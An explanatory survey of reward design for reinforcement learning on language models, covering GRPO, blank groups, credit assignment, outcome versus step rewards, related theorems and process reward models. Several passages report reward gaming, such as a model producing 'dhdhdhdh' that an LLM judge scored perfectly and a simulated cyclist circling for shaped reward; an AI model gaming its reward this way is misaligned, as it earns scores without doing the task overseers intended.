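# Reward signals for reinforcement learning on tasks far from the training data

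## How rewards train a model, and what counts as a distant task

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which write text one small piece, or token, at a time) use it late in training, after the model has learned to imitate a vast amount of human writing. Around 2022, the scores mostly came from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. Developers then turned to problems whose answers a short program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. More recently, they have applied the same training to agents, which are models that browse, run tools and edit files over dozens of turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this history.

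In most of this work the model receives one number per attempt, a 1 or a 0, even though it may have written the equivalent of thirty pages of reasoning. That has worked well on problems that the model could already solve some of the time. Researchers disagree about whether it is enough on problems that the model cannot yet solve, or that resemble nothing in its training. They also disagree about what to add if it isn't. Proposals include scores for separate steps, a grade on each token, written criticism, and several scores at once. These disagreements are hard to follow without knowing how rewards train a model, and some of them come from people using the same words for different things.

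### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To write an answer, it draws a token, appends it, and repeats. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Text is simpler than robotics or video games in that the environment only appends the chosen token, but the sequences are long. A conversation can exceed 10,000 actions, while Clay and colleagues give a range of 250 to 3,000 for the famous game-playing systems.

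In each round of training, the model writes several complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and a grader scores each one. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable, and repeats the process with the adjusted model. The trainer never shows the model a correct solution. Because the model trains only on its own attempts and their scores, the method can only amplify something the model happened to write.

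"Better" needs a baseline, since a score of 1 means little on a problem that the model always gets right. The advantage of an attempt is how much better it did than expected, and it sets the direction and size of the update. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its expectations from a second network, about as large as the model, which has to learn alongside it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network and used the model's other attempts at the same problem as the yardstick. This is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and much of the recent evidence comes from it or from close relatives. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

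$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.58. For every token of an attempt, the trainer computes the parameter change that would make that token more likely, multiplies it by the attempt's advantage, and adds up the results. This pushes the token's probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative.

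The figures above follow the convention in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation instead, which changes them to +1.5 and −0.5. The full objective also limits how much the model changes. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in a single update, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

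*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that was later doubled. Fixed rules scored each attempt by checking the final answer or running the program against test cases, and by checking that the output had the right format. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy on the first try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This result suggests that a single number per attempt can be enough to improve a model substantially.

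### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts are wrong, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0, so the formula would give zero divided by zero for every attempt. Implementations avoid this by putting a small floor under the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), or by setting the advantages to zero. Either way, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gets no signal here even though the grader correctly marked all four answers wrong. Four correct attempts also give no signal, but this matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

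For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick derive the size of the update exactly. If k of G attempts are correct, the update from that problem is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where s̄₊ is the average parameter change that would make the correct attempts more likely, and s̄₋ the same for the incorrect ones. The multiplier σ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 for one success in four, 0.24 for one in sixteen, and 0 for none.

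Blank groups are common even on ordinary training sets. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts in a group receive the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be blank. Koyluoglu counted blank groups directly and found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems.

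On a distant task, far fewer groups contain a success. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁶ chance of containing at least one success, or about 1.6%. The trainer would need about 63 groups, or roughly a thousand attempts, to expect one group with a success to compare against the failures. With groups of 64 attempts, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance is still only 6.2%.

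When a rare success does occur, GRPO gives it a large weight. One correct attempt in sixteen has an advantage of about +3.9, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that this figure grows without limit as successes become rarer. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Some variants omit this division because it favours problems at the extremes of difficulty, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the trainer then gives less weight to problems on which a few attempts succeed and most fail.

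None of this tuning matters when the success rate is exactly zero. Choosing training problems more cleverly doesn't help either, as Koyluoglu says of his own selection method. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO, discards problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. This keeps the number of useful problems per batch steady, but it also excludes the hardest problems from training for as long as every attempt at them fails.

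The standard way to report how far out of reach a problem lies is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With a known success rate p and independent attempts it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the 1.6% above is a pass@16. In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use an estimator that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set out:

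$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

One correct answer in sixteen, for example, gives an estimated pass@4 of 25%. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of 63%, so whether the model can solve it depends on the choice of k.

### Which tokens deserve the credit

GRPO computes one advantage per attempt and applies it to every token in that attempt. In one of the three failures from the worked example, the model might set up the right equation, solve it correctly, and then copy a digit wrongly in the last line. Every token would get −0.58, including those in the correct algebra. The successful attempt might include a wrong approach that the model later abandoned, and those tokens would get +1.73. In an October 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "sucking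 supervision through a straw". The general problem of determining which actions were responsible for a result is called credit assignment.

Over enough attempts, the update assigns blame roughly where it belongs. In Bay and Yearick's formula, it follows the difference between the average correct attempt and the average incorrect one. A sound opening that appears equally often in both mostly cancels out, while a slip that appears only in the failures is still penalized. With fewer attempts the update is noisy, and the noise tends to get worse as attempts get longer. Zhang gives lengths of about 500 tokens for a school-level word problem, 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, and 100,000 to 500,000 for an agent working through a long task. In a long task, one wrong tool call on the third turn brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang's survey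 lists 56 methods for dividing the credit more finely, all published between January 2024 and July 2026.

Credit assignment and the blank group are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Cancelling works only when there are both successes and failures to compare. When every attempt scores zero, there is no credit to divide, so dividing it more finely doesn't help. A method can help there only if it adds information that the final score did not contain.

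### What "scalar reward" can mean

A scalar is a single number. The complaint that scalar rewards are too poor can refer to how many numbers each reward contains, how often rewards arrive, or who supplies them, and each of these can vary independently of the others.

DeepSeek scored its reasoning model separately on accuracy and format, then added the two scores into one reward. A trainer could keep the scores apart, but that alone does not make the feedback more precise. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a model that writes a database query with one wrong column. Several rewards apply to the query, but all its tokens share one combined advantage, so the wrong column gets credit along with the rest.

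A score can come once at the end (an outcome reward), after each step of the reasoning (a step reward), or at every token. Per-token rewards are still scalars, but there are thousands of them. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) objects to "scalar outcome rewards" because a coding environment produces a whole error message and the trainer keeps only one bit of it. In the paper's method, the model rereads its own attempt with the error message in view, and tokens that now look less likely get a negative advantage. The update therefore still uses the error message as numbers, spread across the tokens. Advantages need not follow the same timing as rewards. PPO can estimate a separate advantage for each token from one score at the end, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes.

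The usual opposite of "scalar" or "sparse" in this literature is "dense", which is used even less consistently. Li and colleagues use it for a partial-credit reward for code, where a program that passes seven tests out of ten scores 0.7. This is still a single number given at the end, but it has more possible values than 0 and 1. Clay and colleagues also use "dense" for a score given only at the end, which measures how many edits separate the finished output from a target sentence. Hübotter and colleagues use it for a signal at each token. Because the meanings differ, one paper's finding that dense rewards help, or that they don't, may not apply to the rewards another paper calls dense.

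The reward can come from a fixed program, from a reward model that has learned to predict human or expert judgement, from a stronger teacher model that grades the student's tokens (on-policy distillation), or from the model itself when it is given extra information. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in its reasoning training because it had seen them lead to reward gaming, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Switching from outcome rewards to step rewards often changes the source of the reward too, since a program that can check a final answer usually cannot check a line of argument. If an experiment changes both at once, we cannot tell which of them made the difference.

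### Three kinds of distance

"Out of distribution" is also used loosely. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that researchers used such terms for several different mismatches and often claimed general robustness after testing only one or two. In the benchmarks and small grid-world experiments they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which part of the setting had changed. These findings don't directly concern language models, but the same confusion is easy to find in research on them, where three meanings of the term matter.

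An *unsolved task* is a training problem that the base model (the model before the reinforcement learning in question) fails on every one of many attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses 128 attempts. Any such cutoff will include some problems that the model can solve, but only rarely. If the model's success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it will fail all 128 attempts about 88% of the time, yet a long training run could still find a solution by chance. Failure across a family of similar problems is better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

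An *unfamiliar task* is a test problem of a kind absent from the reinforcement learning data, but some unfamiliar tasks are much further from that data than others. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks and counted every other benchmark as out of domain, including Chinese school mathematics. The model had surely been trained on plenty of similar material earlier. Sun and colleagues used much less familiar tasks. They borrowed the mechanics of an old Flash game, Manufactoria, but designed new puzzles and required solutions in a programming syntax they invented, so no model could have trained on either before.

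An *unfamiliar attempt* is one unlike those on which the grader is known to be reliable, though the task itself may be ordinary. Karpathy told Patel about a training run on mathematics problems, judged by a language model, in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". This string was not in the judge's own training data, and the judge gave it full marks. *DeepSeekMath* addresses a milder form of this problem. As the model changes, an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise it, so DeepSeek also tried retraining the reward model on new attempts.

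This last kind of distance is hard to measure. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares a reward model's internal representation of each response with the average over a sample of the reward model's training examples. Some of the trained models wrote responses that were closer to that average than other models' responses, yet the scores from a set of reward models were less certain for them. Closeness by this measure therefore did not guarantee a dependable score.

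A task can be distant in one of these three ways without being distant in the others. A Chinese algebra exercise can be unfamiliar but easy, and a competition problem can remain unsolved even though the model trained on problems of the same kind. Comparing a final number with the correct one works even when the reasoning is strange, while a language-model judge can fail on simple addition. When a new reward helps a model start making progress on an unsolved family of puzzles, the skill may still not transfer to other kinds of puzzles, so Sun and colleagues test learning and transfer separately. Because a program ran the tests in their experiments, the results don't show whether a learned grader would have stayed reliable as the attempts grew stranger.

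## The case for a single score on the finished attempt

The broadest argument for a single score comes from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which predates today's reasoning models. It proposes that intelligence and the abilities that come with it all serve to maximise reward in a complex environment. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location, so it needs no separate reward for memory or deception.

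The best example for supporters of a single final score is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these together from wins and losses.

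On rewards for finished attempts, the hypothesis is weaker than the title suggests, because it concerns what an agent should maximise and leaves open how often rewards arrive. In the paper's formal set-up, a scalar reward arrives at every time step, and Silver and colleagues write that for long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They respond to the worry that a reward signal carries too little information by saying that an agent can also learn from other signals along the way, such as its own predictions of future reward. They do hold that one number can represent a weighted mixture of goals, but *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes this for goals that conflict.

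AlphaZero also had an advantage that a language model often lacks. Because it played against itself, its opponent was always about equally strong, and every decisive game produced a winner and a loser to compare. The difficulty of an unsolved mathematics problem, by contrast, does not adjust to the model's ability.

### The practical case

Scoring only the final answer is practical because checking an answer takes almost no work once somebody has written down the correct one. Labeling steps takes much more. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) points out that either an expert has to judge every step of every attempt or a formal verifier has to check each inference. Some steps are also hard to judge in isolation, since a proof step that looks irregular may be valid in context.

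According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek also suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so it left the reasoning unconstrained and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers, checked its own work, tried alternative approaches and, at one point, suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these habits.

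DeepSeek's objections to step rewards were about learned reward models in general, including those that score finished answers. It argued that these models risk being gamed, and that retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the whole process. These objections would not apply to a program that mechanically checks each line of a formal proof. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general questions in the last stage of training its final model, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to gaming.

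This freedom also had a drawback, because the model trained purely on checkable tasks mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. DeepSeek then added a reward for the share of words in the right language, accepting slightly worse performance for readable text. These were one company's choices in 2025, with the graders it had then.

A final score also measures what the trainer wants. Emadi gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct. The step scores add up to 99 out of 100 on average, but all 100 steps are correct only 37% of the time. A model can't earn an outcome reward for being mostly right, though it can earn one by reaching the right answer through a mistake, which a step label would catch.

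Outcome training may even teach a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a piece of reasoning succeeded, and is rewarded only for the prediction. If the result depends largely on whether the steps are correct, accurate predictions require thoughts that contain information about the steps. Training then favours such thoughts without any step labels. The guarantee weakens if the predictions remain inaccurate after training, or if the result depends only loosely on the steps.

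### The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under standard assumptions about the data, learning from a single outcome score instead of step-by-step scores increases the number of attempts needed by an amount at most polynomial in the number of steps, H. A polynomial such as H³ grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^H. The conventional wisdom had been that outcome scores made learning fundamentally harder, and a score of 0 or 1 does carry at most one bit of information. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie concluded that if experimenters find a large gap between the two kinds of supervision, the algorithm is the likely cause.

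Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, which differs from the training loop of GRPO. The learner receives a fixed collection of attempts written by some existing policy and has to find a better policy without writing new ones. The data comes in two versions, one with a reward for every step and one with only the sum of those rewards for each attempt.

What the learner can get out of either version depends on coverage, meaning how well the collected attempts represent what a better policy would do. State-action coverage compares single steps:

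$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h}\ \sup_{s_h,\,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s_h, a)}$$

Here d^π(s_h, a) is the probability that the better policy π reaches situation s_h at step h and takes action a, and d^off is the same probability for the policy that wrote the data. Trajectory coverage, C_traj, is the largest such ratio for complete attempts. A small value of either measure means good coverage.

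C_traj can be far larger than C_sa. Suppose a corridor has 20 rooms, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. The data come from someone who picks doors at random, and the best policy always takes the left door. Each left door appears in half of the walks, so C_sa is 2. The all-left walk appears about once in 2²⁰ walks, so C_traj is about a million.

Jia and colleagues showed that the smaller number is enough. Their method searches for step rewards that add up, as nearly as possible, to the recorded total of each attempt. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that expects them. If every left door in the corridor pays a small sum, walks with more left doors have higher totals, and the fit soon reveals which doors pay. For n attempts, the error is bounded by

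$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where J(π) is the true expected reward of policy π, J with the subscript r̂ is the estimate from the fitted step rewards, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the task becomes twice as long, the same guarantee takes eight times as many attempts.

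The hard part of the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might be 0.3 too high in the first half of an attempt and 0.3 too low in the second, so that the total looks right. A new policy might combine the halves differently, so that the errors no longer cancel. Jia and colleagues rule this out for any situation that occurs often in the data. What happens after such a situation depends only on the situation, not on how the attempt got there. If the first-half error varied between attempts, different first halves would be followed by the same mix of second halves, and some of the totals would be clearly wrong. Since the totals fit well, the error before each common situation must be nearly constant, and so must the error after it. Situations that violate this are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often. It therefore spends nearly all its time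 in situations where errors cannot build up.

A second result concerns step rewards that need no step labels at all. Take any policy μ, pause an attempt just before a step and again just after it, and let μ finish the attempt many times from each point. The change in the success rate estimates the advantage of that step under μ:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

with V^μ the success rate before the step and Q^μ the success rate after it. Jia and colleagues proved that a policy that maximises the sum of these advantages also maximises the original reward, whichever policy serves as μ. Suppose that μ's chance of success starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.2, 0.3 and finally 1 as an attempt proceeds. The advantages are −0.1, +0.1 and +0.7. They add up to 0.7, which is the final result minus the starting chance. Every attempt at the problem has the same starting chance, so ranking attempts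 by their summed advantages ranks them by their results.

A common shortcut is to use the success rates themselves as rewards, but this can give a failed attempt more reward than a successful one. The attempt above would receive 0.2 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.5, while another that climbed to 0.9, stayed there for a step and then failed would receive 1.8. Jia and colleagues constructed a task in which this kind of reward selects a policy whose expected reward is at least a third of a point below the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

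If both results carried over to language models, step labels would be convenient but not necessary, because a trainer could derive step rewards from outcome checks and additional attempts.

### Coverage on unsolved tasks

They carry over only in part, because coverage is different for a language model. The situation at any moment is the entire text so far, so two attempts share a situation only if they have been identical up to that point. The possible attempts therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of tokens, state-action coverage essentially becomes trajectory coverage, which removes the advantage that made the theorem surprising. One could treat different wordings of the same equation as a single situation, and the theorem would then apply to this coarser description, provided that the rest of the attempt depends only on the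 equation and not on its wording.

The guarantee is even weaker on tasks that the base model rarely or never solves. If the base model solves a problem with probability p and the better policy always solves it, C_traj is at least 1/p, because the better policy puts all its probability on successful attempts, which have a combined probability of p under the base model. If the base model solves a problem once in a million tries, C_traj is at least a million. If it never solves the problem, C_traj is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Step labels don't help the offline learner here, since the standard guarantees for step rewards also need coverage. On such a task, outcome scores are "no worse" than step labels only in the sense that neither comes with a useful guarantee.

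The result about advantages weakens in a similar way. If μ fails from every unfinished point, its success rate stays at zero until a correct solution is complete. Only the last step of a correct solution then has an advantage above zero, so the step reward computed from μ is equivalent to the outcome reward. The theorem allows any policy as μ, so a stronger model could be used, but the missing information would then come from that model.

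Silver and colleagues argue that existing data will often have a negligible chance of containing what an agent needs for a new problem, so the agent has to try things itself. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) analysed learners that do this in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Using only a score for each finished attempt, their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after roughly C_cov·H³/ε² attempts. Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, and C_cov measures how hard it is for even an ideally chosen dataset to cover all policies at once. A comparable algorithm with step rewards needs fewer attempts by only about a factor of H.

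This result favours outcome rewards if C_cov is small, but it does not transfer directly to GRPO. Chen and colleagues' algorithm explores deliberately, favouring policies that might still be excellent given the evidence so far, whereas GRPO just samples from the current model. Chen and colleagues also show that deliberate exploration can fail. A learner that first fits the step rewards and then uses them to guide exploration, much like the method that works on fixed data, can get stuck, learning nothing from new attempts. Mixing in easier tasks can also provide coverage if they teach the skills that the hard task requires.

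### How much more data outcome scores can require

Even with good coverage, the word "polynomial" can hide a large bill. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the price for fixed data. With only the total reward of each attempt, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, against a lower bound of H³/ε² with step rewards. They proved that the cost remains in a task with two actions per step, predictable consequences and a C_sa of at most 2. They therefore attribute the extra factor of H to squeezing H rewards into one number. Constants aside, a task with 100 steps would take a hundred times as many attempts. (Their exponents are not directly comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, who cap the total reward at 1, while Ren and Xie let it rise to H.)

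*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, gives a smaller ratio for the related problem of training a verifier to recognise faulty chains of reasoning. For a chain of n steps with no redundant steps, outcome labels require about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. All of these penalties are polynomial, so they are compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues.

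The penalty becomes exponential when an attempt counts only if every step is right. Suppose each room in the corridor has two doors, one of them correct, and nobody knows which. A walker wins the prize only by choosing correctly in all 20 rooms. A random walker wins about once in a million walks, and every other walk scores 0, whether it got 19 doors right or none. With step labels, a single walk would reveal the correct door in every room. Ren and Xie proved that on tasks of this kind, a learner with only outcome scores may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even though C_sa is at most 2.

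This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because they assume that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, and here it is a product. One could turn it back into a sum by adding to each situation a record of whether all doors so far were correct, and giving the whole prize at the last door. But this only moves the difficulty from the reward rule to the coverage. A random walker almost never reaches the last room having chosen every door correctly, so C_sa jumps from 2 to about a million.

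A long calculation in which one slip spoils the answer resembles the product more than the sum, but a language model usually does better than a coin flip at each step. At 99% per step, as in Emadi's 100-step example, more than a third of attempts succeed, so GRPO has plenty of successes and failures to compare. At 90% per step, only about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a related limit for algorithms that only need to find good attempts. If an algorithm can only draw attempts from a reference model and look up their final scores, the number of lookups must grow in proportion to the coverage of whole attempts. In the hardest case, an algorithm that makes a fortieth as many lookups as the coverage number has at most a one-in-four chance of finding a successful attempt.

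The gap between step rewards and a single total can be exponential even in two-step tasks. Chen and colleagues constructed a family of such tasks in which the reward depends on d unknown quantities. A learner needs about d²/ε² attempts if it sees the reward for each step, but a number exponential in d if it sees only the total, because the problem is then as hard as finding a hidden direction in d dimensions when the score is flat almost everywhere. Unlike in their favourable result, here they assume a simple formula for the rewards and place no bound on C_cov.

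Emadi derives an exponential penalty from the way an early step's influence fades. Later steps can repair a bad start or ruin a good one, so the final result gradually loses its connection to the beginning. Suppose that after each step there is a 5% chance that a sound line of reasoning turns bad or a bad one turns sound. The statistical difference between a good start and a bad one then shrinks by a factor of η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81 per step. If the difference was Δ² just after the step in question, n outcome scores can reveal it only if the step lies within a "critical horizon" of the end:

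$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million scores and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps at η = 0.9 and 32 at η = 0.7. Doubling the number of scores at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps. Larger groups in GRPO also don't help much if the attempts resemble each other. When the results of any two attempts from the same starting point have correlation ρ, a group of any size is equivalent to at most about 1/ρ independent attempts. Emadi notes that the coverage number in this setting grows exponentially with length, so the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not apply.

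Outcome rewards have a good defence against Emadi's objection. If a million scores are not enough to distinguish a good early step from a bad one, the choice between them barely affects the current model's success rate, so the model loses little by choosing wrongly. This defence is weaker for a model that is still improving. A good start will matter more as the model's later steps become more reliable, and the scores it collected earlier won't show which start was good. Emadi's own remedy is to grade the work at intermediate checkpoints, each of which resets the fading of the signal, but this requires a grader who can judge half-finished work.

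## The case for scoring steps and partial success

Scoring partial success gives the trainer more to compare, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, according to lecture slides by Klassen (2016). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

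### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues assign every situation s a potential Φ(s), which can be any estimate of how promising the situation is. Moving from s to a new situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T add up to

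$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for all attempts at a problem. The extra rewards therefore can't change which policy is best, even if the potential is a bad estimate.

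Klassen's slides illustrate this with a track on which each move earns a reward of -1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every forward move makes a step forward and a step back worth +1 together, so moving back and forth forever earns more than finishing. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position, the step back loses the 3 gained by the step forward, and the round trip earns -2. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change other than adding potential-based rewards or rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy look best in some task.

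The guarantee is less useful for training language models than it sounds. From any point in an attempt, the remaining extra rewards add up to minus the potential at that point, whatever the model writes next. If a trainer credits each token with all the reward that follows it, the extra rewards therefore don't favor one token over another on average. They can still make the updates less noisy, and they can help algorithms that look only a few steps ahead. But if a trainer adds their sum to the final score, GRPO subtracts it out, because the sum is the same for every attempt in the group.

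Most extra rewards for language models lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the potential must be zero at the end of an attempt, but a bonus for good formatting or a partly working program stays in the final score. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard proof does not directly cover one that changes along with the model. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which attempts score best, and that a bonus for every step can favour longer attempts. A language model can't return to an earlier state to collect a bonus again, because its text only grows, but it can collect more bonuses by writing more steps.

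### Graders for single steps

In mathematics, intermediate scores usually come from a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. Uesato and colleagues compared such graders with outcome graders on school word problems in 2022 and found similar final performance. OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. To get more out of each label, OpenAI preferred to show them wrong solutions that the current grader had rated highly.

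Such a grader is trained much like an ordinary language model. After the last token of each step, it predicts the label a person would give, and the training ignores its predictions everywhere else. Lightman and colleagues then scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, so a single suspicious step can give the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 gets about 0.18.

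OpenAI used the scores to choose among finished answers. The model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the solution that the step grader scored highest was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The step grader beat both an outcome grader and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Because the two graders had been trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label differed. The large step grader supplied the labels in place of humans, and step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The step grader also beat the outcome grader on recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

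These results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the model that wrote the solutions never changed. Choosing the best of 1,860 answers works only if at least one of them is correct. A model in training could also learn to game its grader.

Designers of a step grader also have to choose whether to measure a step's correctness or its usefulness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that step labels record whether a step is correct, which need not mean that the solution is on the right path. Restating the question, for example, is always correct but rarely helps, and a wrong step can help if it leads the model to rule out an approach.

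Researchers have found several ways to label steps without humans. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the proof checker Lean judges each step of a formal proof mechanically, and nothing after the first error counts as valid reasoning. For ordinary mathematics, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a language model check each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, then took a majority vote on each step. A grader trained on these votes located errors slightly better than one trained on labels from a checker that saw the answer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer biases a checker toward accepting bad steps when the result is right and rejecting good steps when it is wrong.

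### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed setting each step's reward to the change that step makes in the chance that a second model, called the prover, finishes the attempt correctly. This change is the advantage that Jia and colleagues analysed, with the prover as their policy μ.

Suppose the prover solves a problem in 2 of 10 tries from the question alone, 6 of 10 when given the student's first step, and 5 of 10 when given the first two steps. The first step earns 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 and the second earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If the third step gives a wrong final answer, it earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. GRPO with an outcome reward would have treated all three steps alike.

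The three rewards add up to −0.2. If the trainer credited the first step with all the progress after it too, that step would also get −0.2, and the good start would again count as part of a failure. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own progress, on top of the usual credit for the outcome. The effective reward for action a in situation s is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

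where Q^π is the student's own chance of success after the step, A^μ is the progress as the prover measures it, and α sets its weight. If the student fails from everywhere, Q^π is zero, but the first step in the example still earns 0.4α. This gives up the guarantee of Ng and colleagues, because a step that helps the prover and not the student can now come out ahead.

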